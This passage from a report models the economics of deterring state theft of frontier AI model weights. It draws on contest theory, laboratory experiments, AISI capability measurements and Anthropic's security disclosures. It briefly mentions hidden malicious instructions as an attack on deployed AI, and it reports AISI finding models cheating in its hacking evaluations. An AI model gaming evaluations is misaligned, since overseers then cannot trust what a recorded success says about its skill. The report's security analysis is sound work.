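Bono's main result is that the severity of the weakest-link problem depends on how defenders cover their entry points. He takes the attacker's gain from one extra unit of investment and divides it by the defender's, when neither has yet invested in AI. A ratio above 1 favours the attacker. If a fixed number of analysts have to watch more entry points, each entry point gets less attention and the ratio grows in proportion to the number of entry points. If every warning at one entry point also helps to detect attacks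 at all the others, the ratio doesn't grow.

For example, suppose the ratio is 0.2 with one entry point. With ten entry points and no sharing of warnings, it rises to 2, which gives the attacker the advantage. If a warning is half as useful at the other entry points as where it arose, the ratio is only 0.36. Partial sharing therefore provides most of the benefit of full sharing, which returns the ratio to 0.2.

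More entry points give the attacker more chances, even when the ratio stays the same. Bono also takes the degree of sharing as given and doesn't work out what it costs, so a developer can't use his result to decide how much of its budget to move from separate defences into shared detection. The result does suggest that the earlier table, which assumes that spending on one route never helps protect another, is too pessimistic for a company whose security teams work from the same information.

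Better detection may change how a determined state attacks without stopping the attack. When the prize is very large, Bono expects the attacker to switch from complicated operations that leave traces in many places to simpler ones. The simpler operations are less powerful, so the defender is still better off.

Bono extends the argument informally to many companies. Each has a reason to spend too much on its own protection, because that protection works partly by pushing attackers towards other companies. Each also has a reason to contribute too little to shared warnings, because most of the benefit goes to others. He presents this as a conjecture that follows from standard economics and hasn't derived it from a model with several defenders.

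### Buying testing and repair

Majumdar and Chavan separate two of the things security spending pays for. Automated testing and human red teams (people hired to attack a system so that its owner can fix it) find weaknesses before an attacker does. Incident response finds and repairs a breach after it happens. Their paper is about attacks on AI systems in use, such as malicious instructions hidden in a document, but its economics is close to the rule used here.

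A defender who keeps testing a system will eventually fix all its weaknesses if their number is fixed, every round of testing has at least some minimum chance of finding each one, and repairs work and last. With 1,000 weaknesses and at least a 5 percent chance of finding each one per round, the model's formula gives at least a 99 percent chance of fixing them all within 231 rounds.

New features can add weaknesses faster than testing removes them. The defender may then fix each weakness eventually but still have some open at any given moment, and a thief who needs only one way in can exploit them.

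In the second part of the paper, the defender chooses its spending first and the attacker sees it. The two sides then race to find a weakness. The attacker's chance of winning is its search rate divided by the sum of both sides' rates, which is the contest function again with testing in place of fortification. If the attacker wins, it benefits for as long as the breach lasts. It stays out if

discovery rate × repair rate ≥ (attacker's benefit per unit of time × its search productivity) / cost of search

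Faster repair can therefore substitute for more testing, because a thief gains less from a breach that ends quickly.

If repair speed is fixed, the paper's model gives the same condition as the adapted rule: deterrence is worth buying only if the defender's loss share is at least twice k. Majumdar and Chavan also find that when neither testing nor repair is cheap enough to justify deterrence, the defender may accept some breaches and pay for one, both or neither.

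The numerical examples, which aren't calibrated to real attacks, show how the defender's mix of spending changes as attacks get cheaper. When each unit of attack costs 0.6, the defender deters the attacker at a cost of 2.58, or 3.40 if it can only buy testing. At a price of 0.25, deterrence is no longer worthwhile, and breaches succeed 58 percent of the time whether or not the defender can buy faster repair, but with faster repair they last less than half as long on average. At 0.125, the defender spends its extra money only on repair.

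That last result doesn't apply to stolen weights. Incident response can shut an intruder out of a network, but it can't retrieve a file the intruder has already copied, so repair helps only if the defender stops the intruder before the copying is finished. The examples with testing alone are therefore the better guide. In those, as the price of attack falls from 0.6 to 0.125, the best rate of discovery drops from 6.7 to 1.4, because the defender can no longer buy enough safety to justify the cost.

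### Which side's costs are falling faster

AI can make both attack and defence cheaper, but θ changes only if one side gains proportionally more than the other. If attackers get twice as much from each dollar and defenders get one and a half times as much, θ rises by a third, and so does the cost of deterrence, from $10 billion to $13.3 billion in the example.

Britain's AISI has measured one side of this in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), which tracks how long a hacking task, in human expert time, a model can complete 80 percent of the time. In February, AISI estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its estimate of eight months the previous November. Two models released later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did substantially better than either trend predicted, though AISI couldn't yet tell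 whether they marked a new trend.

AISI also tested models on two simulated company networks. One requires a 32-step attack, which a newer version of Mythos Preview completed in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 completed in 3. The same version of Mythos Preview completed the other network, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

These doubling times don't translate directly into growth in θ, because an AI that can do tasks twice as long doesn't make a theft half as expensive. A thief may still need a bribed employee or months of patient work, and AI may do little to make these cheaper. If θ did double every 4.7 months and defence didn't improve, k would rise from 0.1 to 0.25 in a little over six months, and beyond 0.25 deterrence isn't worth buying.

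The simulated networks also had no active defenders, and the models began with access to them. AISI says its evidence doesn't show how these abilities would work against defended, real-world systems. Only those systems matter for θ, which measures attack against defence.

The measurements are uncertain in other ways. Only six tasks in the set take an expert eight hours or more, and the newest models completed nearly all of them, so AISI can't measure the upper limit of their abilities. AISI also limited how much text each model could process per task to keep results comparable over time, so the results understate what a thief with more computing power could do. In a separate post in July, AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so a recorded success may need checking before it counts as evidence of skill.

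There is no comparable trend for defence. *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams To "Get Ahead"*, an article in the trade publication Expert Insights, quotes a British official as saying that government teams are finding vulnerabilities that would have taken "weeks or months to find". *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes AISI's test of whether models can find faults in its own systems. The National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on security, has set out with AISI how AI could help defenders strengthen their systems and detect threats. Futurescot reports that the centre has also warned that AI could shift the balance in favour of attackers.

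Bono points out that an attacker can use a newly discovered weakness immediately, while a defender has to fix it across many systems that customers are using, without breaking anything else. If AI makes discovery much easier for both sides but repair only slightly easier, attackers gain more at first. Over time, a defender that keeps up with repairs may run out of easy weaknesses to fix, which would help it against all attackers.

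A developer has some advantages here over an ordinary company. It can use its best models on its own systems before anyone else has them, and redesign the few systems that hold its weights without waiting for thousands of customers to update. Finding out whether these outweigh the attacker's advantages would require tests with an active defender and a record of what each side spent. AISI plans to add active defences to its simulated networks.

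## Do people in experiments deter, tolerate and attack as the models predict?

Economists and psychologists have tested models of attack and defence by paying people, mostly students, to play them. Players usually respond in the direction the theory predicts. They attack more when attack becomes more effective, and they nearly stop when visible guarding makes it unprofitable. But when attackers and defenders choose at the same time, both tend to spend far more on fighting than the theory predicts.

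### A predator that sees the defence first

*An experimental test of a predator–prey model of appropriation* (Carter and Anderton, 2001) is the closest test of the theory. It uses Grossman and Kim's 1996 model, in which a poor predator may put everything into attack. According to *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)* (Duffy and Kim, 2003), a defending player in the experiment first divided an endowment between production and guarding, and an attacking player saw that choice and then divided a separate endowment between production and predation.

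The model predicts that as attack becomes more effective, the predator will go from spending nothing on it to spending its whole budget, and then to spending only part of it. The predator starts attacking when deterrence would take too much of the defender's resources. It later cuts back because a very effective attack takes most of what it can with fewer resources. In the one-sided example above, where the defender has 100 units, a predator with a budget of 12 would spend nothing on attack at θ = 0.25, all 12 at θ = 4, and about 11 at θ = 9.

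Carter and Anderton found that behaviour moved clearly and substantially towards the predicted outcomes over eight decision periods, mostly in the first several. Each defender met each attacker only once, so nobody could punish an opponent later. The experiment is therefore a fair test of the claim that the order of moves alone can prevent attacks.

Other experiments found similar results. In *Can Foreign Aid Buy Investment?* (2008), Bruner and Oxoby had pairs of players meet once under stronger or weaker property rights. Stronger rights reduced conflict and raised investment. Duffy and Kim describe a 1998 experiment by Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith in which players produced less when the rules made taking more effective.

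### Guarding alone and guarding together

In Duffy and Kim's experiment, 63 undergraduates played 30 rounds in six groups. Each round, players chose to be producers or predators. Producers split their time between production and guarding, and the usual contest function, with θ = 3.4, divided the output.

In three groups of ten, everyone chose at the same time, and each producer decided how much to guard. The other three groups had an eleventh player who acted as the government. This player moved first, announced a level of guarding that every producer had to follow, and earned the same as a producer. The table compares the predictions with the averages for the last ten rounds.

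| | Time spent guarding, predicted | Time spent guarding, observed | Predators out of ten, predicted | Predators out of ten, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each producer decides | 70% | 56% | 7 | slightly over 7 |
| One player decides first | 80% | 79% | 0 | 0.6 |

The average of 0.6 predators per round makes deterrence look weaker than it was. In three of those 30 rounds, the government player tried 70 percent guarding instead of 80, and at least four players chose predation each time. Those three rounds account for at least 12 of the roughly 17 choices to prey. In the other 27 rounds, with guarding at 80 percent, players chose predation at most about five times in 270 decisions.

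Government players made this cut from 80 to 70 percent eight times in the experiment. They told Duffy and Kim that they had hoped everyone would keep producing, so that the group could phase out protection. Each time, between four and eight of the ten players became predators, which matches the sudden return of attacks that the theory predicts when a defender drops just below the deterrence level.

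Unlike real predators, the players had a printed table showing what they would earn from predation at every level of guarding. The government player also both made guarding visible in advance and solved the problem of getting producers to agree on it, so the results don't show the effect of each change separately.

One group without a government player guarded only 29 percent of the time in the last ten rounds. Twice, all ten players in that group chose predation and nobody produced anything.

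Although the players guarded too little, they averaged $28.60, more than the roughly $21 (including $5 for turning up) they would have averaged at the predicted equilibrium. They earned more because time not spent guarding went into production, even if predators took much of the result. This fits Grossman's argument that inventors guard too much from society's point of view. Players in the groups with a government averaged $34.95.

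### When moving first provokes a fight

Visible spending doesn't always discourage an opponent. *Contests with sequential moves* (2024) reports an experiment in which three players competed in every possible order. In theory, early movers spend heavily and later movers give way, so total spending rises as the game gets more stages. In the experiment, later movers responded aggressively, early movers learned to give way, and total spending fell with more stages.

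All three players in that experiment were competing to win, so an early mover's spending reduced the others' chances. A fortification does not harm anyone who stays away from it. This difference may be why guarding made Duffy and Kim's players less aggressive while early spending provoked the players in this experiment, though neither experiment tests that explanation.

### How often attacks succeed and who overspends

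Psychologists have mostly studied a simpler contest, in which an attacker and a defender each receive 10 units and decide at the same time how much to spend on the conflict. If the attacker spends more, it takes everything the defender has left. Otherwise both keep whatever they didn't spend.

Because the higher spender always wins, each side should vary its spending unpredictably. In equilibrium, the attacker spends nothing in 40 percent of rounds, and neither side ever spends more than 6. An attacker who spends all 10 can win back at most 10, and only if the defender has spent nothing.

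De Dreu, Gross and colleagues (2024), in *On Being Unpredictable and Winning*, combined nine such experiments with 650 participants. Attackers spent an average of 4.40, 68 percent more than the predicted 2.62, and defenders spent 5.24, 55 percent more than the predicted 3.38. Conflict used up about 46 percent of the players' combined resources, compared with a predicted 30 percent.

Attacks still succeeded about as often as the models predict. *Political games of attack and defence* (De Dreu, Pliskin and colleagues, 2021) gives a predicted success rate of about 30 percent and reports similar rates in the laboratory. Overspending by attackers and defenders largely cancels out, so a success rate close to the prediction doesn't show that either side is spending sensibly.

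People don't always overspend. *Oxytocin promotes coordinated out-group attack during intergroup conflict in humans* reports contests between groups of three in which players who took a placebo spent less than predicted on both attack and defence. Attackers won 22 percent of the time, compared with a predicted 32 percent.

Chowdhury and Topolyan point out that a defender can rationally outspend an attacker without being biased by a dislike of losing what they already have. The predicted spending of 3.38 by the defender and 2.62 by the attacker is another example. Only defenders' spending above the prediction needs a psychological explanation.

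De Dreu and colleagues offer three explanations in their 2021 paper for why people depart from the models' predictions. Some players value winning or don't mind harming others, some can't work out the costs and benefits well, and some misjudge their opponents, since attackers may be too hopeful and defenders too fearful. The 2024 analysis favours the desire to win as an explanation for erratic attackers, who won more of their contests but tended to earn less.

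A predator that values success for its own sake is harder to deter. In the spending rule above, this has the same effect as a larger gain share γ. In the earlier illustration with k at 0.1, if prestige makes a successful theft worth 50% more to the predator, the cost of deterrence rises from $10 billion to $15 billion. If k starts at 0.2, the same change raises it to 0.3, and a defender with a loss share of one half should no longer pay for deterrence.

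*Cyber Security* reports an experiment that presented the contest as hacking and varied the penalties for defenders. Under one set of penalties, they defended 31 percent of the time instead of 46, and attacks rose from 33 to 45 percent. The players again responded in the expected direction.

### Defending several targets

If a thief needs only one route to the weights, the defender is in a weakest-link contest. Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2010), in *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks*, tested a game in which the attacker won by capturing any one target and the defender had to hold them all. In the version where whoever spent more on a target always won it, players behaved much as predicted. Attackers went after at most one target more than 80 percent of the time, and defenders covered every target about 90 percent of the time.

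When spending only improved the odds, as in the contest function used here, the theory predicted a single level of spending, but players' choices were scattered over the whole range. The earlier calculations for several routes assume this kind of contest and a predator that spreads its effort evenly, but real attackers may behave less regularly.

Defenders may also be slower to give up than the theory predicts. Chowdhury and Topolyan cite an experiment by Deck and Sheremeta in which a defender had to survive a series of attacks. In theory, the defender should fight every battle if the prize is valuable enough and otherwise surrender at once. The players kept fighting significantly more often than predicted. Under the rule, the defender in the example with ten separate routes should spend almost nothing, and a real company would probably find that equally hard to do.

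### Theft in AI race games

Role-playing exercises are closer to the subject of model weights but are much weaker tests. In Intelligence Rising, players act as governments and AI companies racing to develop very powerful AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events, according to structured interviews with three senior facilitators.

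Such a game shows which moves occur to people when they play a government or a company. That is useful to a developer that doubts whether a rival state would think of stealing its model. The game can't show how often theft will happen, because the players risk no real agents or diplomatic relations, and the rules set how hard theft is. The game is also meant to make participants aware of catastrophic risks from AI, which may encourage them to look for hostile moves.

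In the games, the side losing the race often used military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI. In the economic models, a predator that can't profit from theft goes back to production. But a state that fears falling behind may turn to sabotage or force instead, so preventing theft wouldn't necessarily make the developer safe.

### Measuring a contest function outside the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can't measure how effective real attacks are, because the experimenter sets the contest function. Duffy and Kim set θ to 3.4, so their results show how people behave at that value, but not what θ is for a network intrusion.

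In 2006, Garfinkel and Skaperdas found that this kind of estimate was missing for armed conflict. It would require data on both sides' spending and the results of many contests, including failed attacks. Those data are especially hard to get for espionage, because agencies keep the cost of their operations secret and some attempts go unnoticed.

The shape of the function is uncertain too. In the most common version, a power m measures how reliably the bigger spender wins:

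p = h^m / (h^m + (θz)^m)

Setting m = 1 gives the formula used so far. If θ is 1 and the defender spends twice as much as the attacker, the defender's chance of winning is 67 percent at m = 1 and 80 percent at m = 2. In the contests De Dreu and colleagues studied, the bigger spender always wins, which corresponds to an infinitely large m. Garfinkel and Skaperdas also describe a version in which only the difference between the budgets matters, so 110 against 100 gives the same odds as 20 against 10.

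How much does m matter for deterrence? The following calculation extends the spending rule above and is not a published result. At m = 2, the predator's average return on each unit of attack is

γVθ²z / (h² + θ²z²)

This reaches its maximum, kV / (2h), when θz = h. The predator therefore never gains by attacking once h reaches kV/2, which is half the level needed for deterrence at m = 1. At m = 2, small attacks achieve so little that the predator has to spend heavily to have a reasonable chance of success.

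For any m of 1 or more, the deterrence level lies between kV/2 and kV. If the weights are worth $100 billion and k is 0.1, that is between $5 billion and $10 billion. An error in m within this range changes the cost of deterrence by at most a factor of two, while a tenfold error in θ changes it tenfold. A developer with a limited budget for testing its defences would therefore learn more from measuring θ than m.

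### From students to intelligence agencies

The students in Duffy and Kim's experiment earned around $30 in about 75 minutes. An intelligence agency has far more at stake and employs specialists to plan its operations, so it may calculate better than the students did. But its officials spend public money, and a successful theft may help their careers more than the cost of the operation hurts them. That could make an agency overspend even more than the students did.

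The students could also learn from the results of every round, yet the government players still needed about ten rounds on average to find the deterrence level. A developer whose best model is stolen can't start over, and if it never discovers the theft, it can't learn from it. Behaviour in the early rounds, before players had learned how much guarding was enough, may therefore be the better guide to a first serious attempt to steal a frontier model.

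Students may also attack less aggressively than professionals. De Dreu and colleagues report that people who care about others' welfare invest less in attack, and argue that repeated conflicts favour people who care less. People whom an agency recruits and promotes for successful espionage may have few of the scruples that restrain some students.

For these reasons, the experiments are more useful for predicting the direction of a response than its size. The amounts that students spent on attack can't be scaled up into an agency's budget, but their behaviour suggests that deterrence can work on ordinary people who understand that an attack won't be profitable. A developer that has chosen deterrence also has a reason to spend somewhat more than the calculated minimum, because some attackers want to win however much they have to spend, and a small shortfall can bring many attackers back. The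 right margin depends on the agency the developer faces.

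## What do AI developers spend on security now, and what would strong protection cost?

Anthropic has published some figures on its security staffing, but they don't include a budget in dollars. In 2025 it expected that protecting its weights against criminals and ordinary insiders would take 5 to 10 percent of its employees, and in 2026 it temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work. The closest thing to a price for protection against the most capable states is one specialist's guess of a third of a company's budget.

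### Security staff at Anthropic

In his February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish recalled that he and one colleague, both part-time, were Anthropic's whole security team in 2022. He estimated that the team had since grown to a few dozen people and expected it to double soon.

The 5 to 10 percent figure comes from the May 2025 version of Anthropic's safety policy, which the company has since rewritten. It is the share of employees Anthropic expected to need for "security and security-adjacent work", so it doesn't show how many did that work. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an outside assessment, calls the estimate vague and says the company should instead set a measurable threshold for its protective measures to meet. Such a threshold would be a better guide to safety than a staff count.

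Security's share of staff also differs from its share of spending, because AI developers spend heavily on computing. Suppose pay makes up a quarter of a developer's costs and security staff earn the company average. If security staff are 5 to 10 percent of employees, their pay is 1.25 to 2.5 percent of total spending. Equipment and outside contractors would add to that.

The 150 engineers moved to work on security, reliability and privacy during a company-wide effort that began in April 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the security team thought the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Some researchers also left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work.

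If the 150 engineers spent three months on this and each cost the company $1 million a year, their time cost about $38 million. Both assumptions are illustrative. The total leaves out the cost of delayed features, which may have been larger, and includes some work that had little to do with protecting weights.

Some of the changes address the many routes to the weights. Anthropic closed some routes by reducing the number of accounts with permanent access to systems that hold the weights. It also set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, which makes theft harder however an intruder got in.

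### Which attackers developers prepare for

Anthropic's 2025 policy covers attackers including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, and state hackers who use broad methods without singling out the company. It excludes states that specifically target Anthropic, about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and insiders who have or can request access to the systems that process weights. RAND's SL3 covers insiders more fully, so Anthropic's standard appears to fall somewhat short of it.

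The policy leaves out the strongest attackers because Anthropic expected tests to confirm that the model would add little to their ability to do harm. But a state might steal a model for its commercial value, or to speed up its own research, even if the model didn't help it build weapons.

Anthropic put this standard into effect with Claude Opus 4, as its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* still aims for strong protection against most attackers, but says the company can't guarantee any particular level of effectiveness against future attackers. Anthropic wants to have made most of the improvements on a list of key security measures by July 2027. The public version sensibly omits some details that could help attackers, but protection can't deter attackers who don't know about it.

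According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some AI developers commit to protecting their weights against cybercrime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

Two specialists have guessed where the industry stands on RAND's scale, though neither estimate is based on published audits. In early 2024, Ladish placed most leading developers between SL2 and SL3. Lisa Thiergart (2025), writing in *Security* in May, gave a similar estimate. She said most were finishing SL2 and approaching SL3, a few were starting on SL4, and some were much further behind. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI companies to defend against the most capable states.

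Anthropic's 2025 policy calls for audits, including break-in attempts by outside experts and independent checks of its assumptions about attackers. The auditors report their findings to the company's management, so outsiders can't learn from the policy alone how well the defences performed.

Auditors also lack a finished standard for AI data centres. In July 2026, the American standards agency NIST released its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* as an initial draft for public comment. NIST's agenda for a workshop that month lists talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the task force's standard for SL5, and a framework from CAISI. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, by the American think tank FAI, finds that few existing standards do enough about the signals that equipment gives off, which a spy can pick up and decode. Most of those that do are for classified sites.

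### What the higher levels require

RAND's benchmarks list the measures for each level without prices, but RAND says cost and effort rise significantly from one level to the next. The table shows some of the main measures added at each level. A dash means the benchmark doesn't specify how many independent layers to use.

| Level | Independent layers of defence | Some of the main additions |
|---|---|---|
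| SL1 | – | Standard commercial security products and basic access controls |
| SL2 | – | Industry best practice throughout the company, and outside reviews |
| SL3 | 2 | Interfaces that make weights hard to copy, and tests by elite outside teams |
| SL4 | 4 | Hardware limits on outgoing data, and staff with experience of intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | 8 | A completely isolated network for stored weights, and tight limits on suppliers |

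Stopping stronger attackers costs more partly because they beat each layer of security more often, so more layers are needed. For illustration, an attacker who beats any single layer 70 percent of the time would get through four independent layers about 24 percent of the time, and through eight about 6 percent of the time. Real layers are rarely independent, because an employee with broad access may be able to get past several at once.

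RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. According to Ladish, an interim version of RAND's work suggested that some of the necessary research might take up to five years. He guessed that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's total budget, but said the estimate wasn't well calibrated. That would be 13 to 27 times the company's current security spending if it spent only the staff costs in the earlier illustration.

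### Buildings and chips

Developers have to pay some of the cost of strong protection before it can stop any theft. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on measures that take years to prepare. The draft calls for sealed rooms, normally without windows, that block radio signals and have two sets of interlocking doors at each entrance. It also requires separate shielded enclosures for equipment that handles the most sensitive models.

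Developers would also need different chips. The draft calls for AI chips that keep a model's data away from the rest of the computer, so an intruder who controls the computer still can't read the weights. Chip designers have to include such features before a design is final, so AI companies need to ask for them years ahead. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have some of these protections, but they rely partly on the computer's main processor, and Nvidia doesn't claim they withstand physical attack.

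The SIA (2025), a trade body for the security industry, gives a rule of thumb that physical security makes up 1 to 1.5 percent of a data centre's construction cost, though it calls this an older figure. For a $10 billion data centre, that is $100 million to $150 million. If we assume for illustration that protection against top states would cost ten times as much, the total is $1 billion to $1.5 billion, or $200 million to $300 million a year over five years. This doesn't include the cost of developing new chips.

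### Running costs

Guards, background checks and monitoring cost money every year. The SL5 draft has the company sort its staff into five levels of sensitivity and recheck them every 13 to 18 months, most often for those closest to the weights. Two authorised people must be in the protected areas at all times and must escort anyone without the highest clearance. The draft says that a private company can't vet its staff as thoroughly as a government can.

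Security alarms can also be expensive because, as FAI points out, shutting down AI computers to contain a breach wastes computing time. Equipment that cost $10 billion and lasts five years loses about $5.5 million of its value a day, so a week's shutdown to investigate an alarm would waste about $38 million. Developers therefore have a reason to ignore doubtful alarms, which may help an intruder.

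### Slower research

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, argues in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that the main drawback of strong security is that it slows a company down. For example, fewer people can work directly on a model, and researchers who can't share ideas may miss each other's mistakes. He thinks no company could accept a measure that halved the speed of its research or product development.

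A company whose research runs 10 percent slower for a year finishes 1.2 months behind where it would have been, and one whose research runs 50 percent slower finishes six months behind. In 2025, Brundage thought no leading developer was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so the larger slowdown would have erased any developer's lead.

The slowdown can also cost more than the building. If a developer spends $10 billion a year on research, a 10 percent slowdown wastes about $1 billion a year. That is at least three times the yearly building cost in the previous illustration, even when that cost includes ten times the usual spending on physical security.

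The SL5 draft proposes limiting the slowdown by keeping the weights in small protected areas called weight enclaves. The company has to test and approve all code before it runs in an enclave, but programmers can try out new code more quickly in the wider network. Each enclave has to be in a single building, and large transfers between enclaves have to travel on encrypted physical media. Companies that train one model across several distant data centres might therefore have to change how they do this or stop.

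Anthropic has begun to measure the slowdown by running workloads in prototypes of a highly secure research environment. Its October 2026 update says that most of the work was for this purpose, but doesn't say how much the prototypes reduced productivity.

A developer might be able to delay the slowdown. The task force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. They would pay for buildings and chips early but restrict research only when they needed to. Suppose the buildings cost $1.5 billion, the slowdown costs $1 billion a year, and the developer needs full protection in two of the next five years. Restricting research only in those two years would bring the total cost to $3.5 billion, compared with $6.5 billion for restricting it in all five.

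The saving depends on recognising the danger in time. A stolen copy stays useful for at least about six months, so someone who steals the weights before the switch is complete could get most of the benefit.

### Is protection against the strongest states feasible?

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed most about the highest security levels. Some thought SL3 was enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state that had made the theft a priority.

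The pessimists have strong evidence about how determined states behave. Ladish describes how China stole designs for the American F-35 fighter, after the United States had spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property alone. The hackers broke into less secure companies involved in the project and used them to reach others. AI developers also rely on many suppliers. *AI Security Priorities* calls protecting weights against the strongest adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security.

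Traditional ways of protecting secrets may not suit AI companies. Thiergart says that American security clearances take too long, and that dividing up information as strictly as secret government programmes do would have "prohibitive productivity costs". Brundage adds that many essential researchers are not American citizens. If strict rules drove them to a competitor or another country, the company could lose the advantage it was trying to protect.

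Brundage nevertheless thinks that guarding weights is hard but worth it. He thinks companies can contain weights because the files are huge and few people need direct access to them, though he doesn't expect companies to keep most of their research ideas secret. He wants this protection only for models that justify the cost.

A large model file takes a long time to steal if the company limits how fast data can leave the data centre. For example, an outgoing connection of 100 kilobytes a second can carry about 500 simultaneous text answers at 50 tokens a second each, assuming four bytes per token. A thief who used the whole connection would need more than seven months to copy a 2-terabyte model.

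The same limit would be impractical for a popular product. Half a million simultaneous answers would need 100 megabytes a second, and at that speed a thief could copy the whole file in under six hours. A thief using 1 percent of the connection to avoid notice would need only 23 days. These illustrative figures may explain why RAND's experts disagreed about rate limits. Such limits look much more practical for a model that a company uses only for its own research than for one that serves the public.

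That difference could become more important. Thiergart and colleagues expect the most valuable models to be those that automate AI research, and they think developers may earn more by using these models internally than by selling access. Strong limits on outgoing data would cost such a developer less, though its researchers would still have to work within them.

Brundage compares weights with nuclear weapons and with the secret keys that protect internet traffic, both of which have stayed fairly secure while remaining usable. Weights are harder to lock away, because a company has to load them onto many chips and keep them running. An important key can sit in a vault and be used rarely, and nuclear weapons spend nearly all their time in storage. These examples show that heavy protection can work, but they are little help in estimating how much it would slow an AI company.

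His goal for security is to make stealing weights much more expensive than recreating them. This closely matches deterrence in the predation models.

Anthropic's experience supports parts of both views. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built its prototypes and planned to run models in isolated environments in the near future, though it had done little work on the physical security those environments would need. This is progress towards SL5, but far from proof that a company can operate at that level.

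### How much attackers and other defenders spend

Thiergart and colleagues designed their standard to resist an operation with a budget of up to $1 billion and the equivalent of 1,000 highly skilled people working for years. They assume a top state could mount such an operation. The budget has at least one rough precedent in Stuxnet, the computer attack on Iran's nuclear programme, which Brundage says reportedly cost about $1 billion.

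Operations that cost $1 billion must be rare, so a developer that prepares for one is preparing for very few possible attackers. RAND cites a 2020 budget of at least $3.7 billion for the US Defense Department's cyber operations, plus $2.6 billion for training. A single $1 billion operation would have taken more than a quarter of that $3.7 billion. RAND also cites reports that North Korea's whole cyber budget was between $400 million and $800 million.

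Even for those few, the full cost of an operation can overstate the cost of one more theft. RAND points out that states develop tools and access that they use many times, so another theft costs them much less than starting from nothing. If a $1 billion operation relies on tools the state already has and adds only $100 million in costs, each extra dollar is ten times as effective as the full cost implies. The predator decides whether to attack based on that extra cost, so θ and the cost of deterrence should both be ten times as high.

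Comparisons with other defenders also need care. Brundage says that countries have spent billions of dollars and hundreds of thousands of person-years on keeping nuclear weapons safe and ready for use. But that effort covers many sites over decades, and much of it would have been needed even if nobody had wanted to steal a weapon. The 1 to 1.5 percent for data centres covers only physical security, and the SIA figure is for data centres in general, most of which don't hold anything a foreign state would spend $1 billion to steal.

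### Which numbers a predation model needs

Of the four numbers in the spending rule, the value of the weights (V) has the most evidence, though that evidence is about what the weights cost to make. *AI Security Priorities* puts the cost of training a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on national AI capability, cites modelling by Epoch AI in which the cost of the final training run has grown by a factor of 3.5 each year since 2020. On that trend, a single run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

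A developer presumably expects a model to earn more than it cost, so V, the value of the weights, could be much higher than that cost. If k is 0.1, the deterrence level is $100 million for weights worth $1 billion and $10 billion for weights worth $100 billion. The value assigned to the weights can therefore matter more than any detail of the security plan.

The predator's gain (γV) also depends on what it would cost to build a similar model instead. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, by 2026 a developer could spend less than $10 million to rebuild a model that had cost tens of millions to train three years earlier. A state with enough chips has little reason to spend much more than the rebuilding cost on stealing such a model, unless it is in a hurry. For the newest model, the time saved may be most of the thief's gain.

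A predator's attack budget also indicates how much it stands to gain. Under the spending rule, the predator spends at most γV/4, a quarter of what the copy is worth to it, and it spends that much when the defender spends a quarter of the deterrence level. A state willing to spend $1 billion on a theft would therefore have to value the copy at $4 billion or more. This follows from the rule and is not an estimate of what any state would spend.

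The deterrence level is θγV, where γV is the copy's value to the state. If that value is $4 billion, deterrence costs $2 billion when θ is 0.5 and $20 billion when θ is 5. The defender can calculate this cost without knowing V and γ separately. Deterrence is worth buying only if the defender's own possible loss, λV, is at least twice that cost, so the defender also needs to know λV.

There is little direct evidence for λ, because no one has publicly confirmed a theft of a leading developer's finished weights. A developer can estimate how many customers it might lose to a rival with a copy, but would find it much harder to put a value on the harm a hostile state could do.

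The best published evidence for θ is expert judgement. RAND lists 38 ways to attack and scores, from 1 to 5, how likely each is to work for each of five classes of attacker. RAND mostly assumes an ordinary technology company with SL1 defences, and the scores don't measure how much the chance of success falls when the company spends more, which is what θ measures. The experts agreed much less about the strongest attackers than about the weaker ones.

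A developer could roughly estimate θ by paying a team to attempt a theft. When the theft has an even chance of succeeding, h equals θz, so θ is the defender's spending divided by the attacker's. If a company spends $100 million on protection and the team needs $20 million to succeed half the time, θ is 5. A hired team can't bribe or threaten employees, and it may not have a state's stock of secret tools, so the real θ could be higher.

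### Why a small share of spending doesn't prove underspending

The gap between 1 or 2 percent of a developer's budget and Ladish's guess of a third doesn't prove that the developer spends far too little, and the spending rule shows why. Suppose that the weights are worth $100 billion and λ is 0.5, as in the earlier illustration, and that the defender spends $6.25 billion on security. The table shows how good that choice is for different values of k, with money in billions of dollars.

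| k | Best spending | Chance of theft if the defender spends 6.25 | Is 6.25 the right amount? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 2 | 0 | Too much |
| 0.0625 | 6.25 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 20 | 44% | Too little |
| 1 | 6.25 | 75% | Yes |

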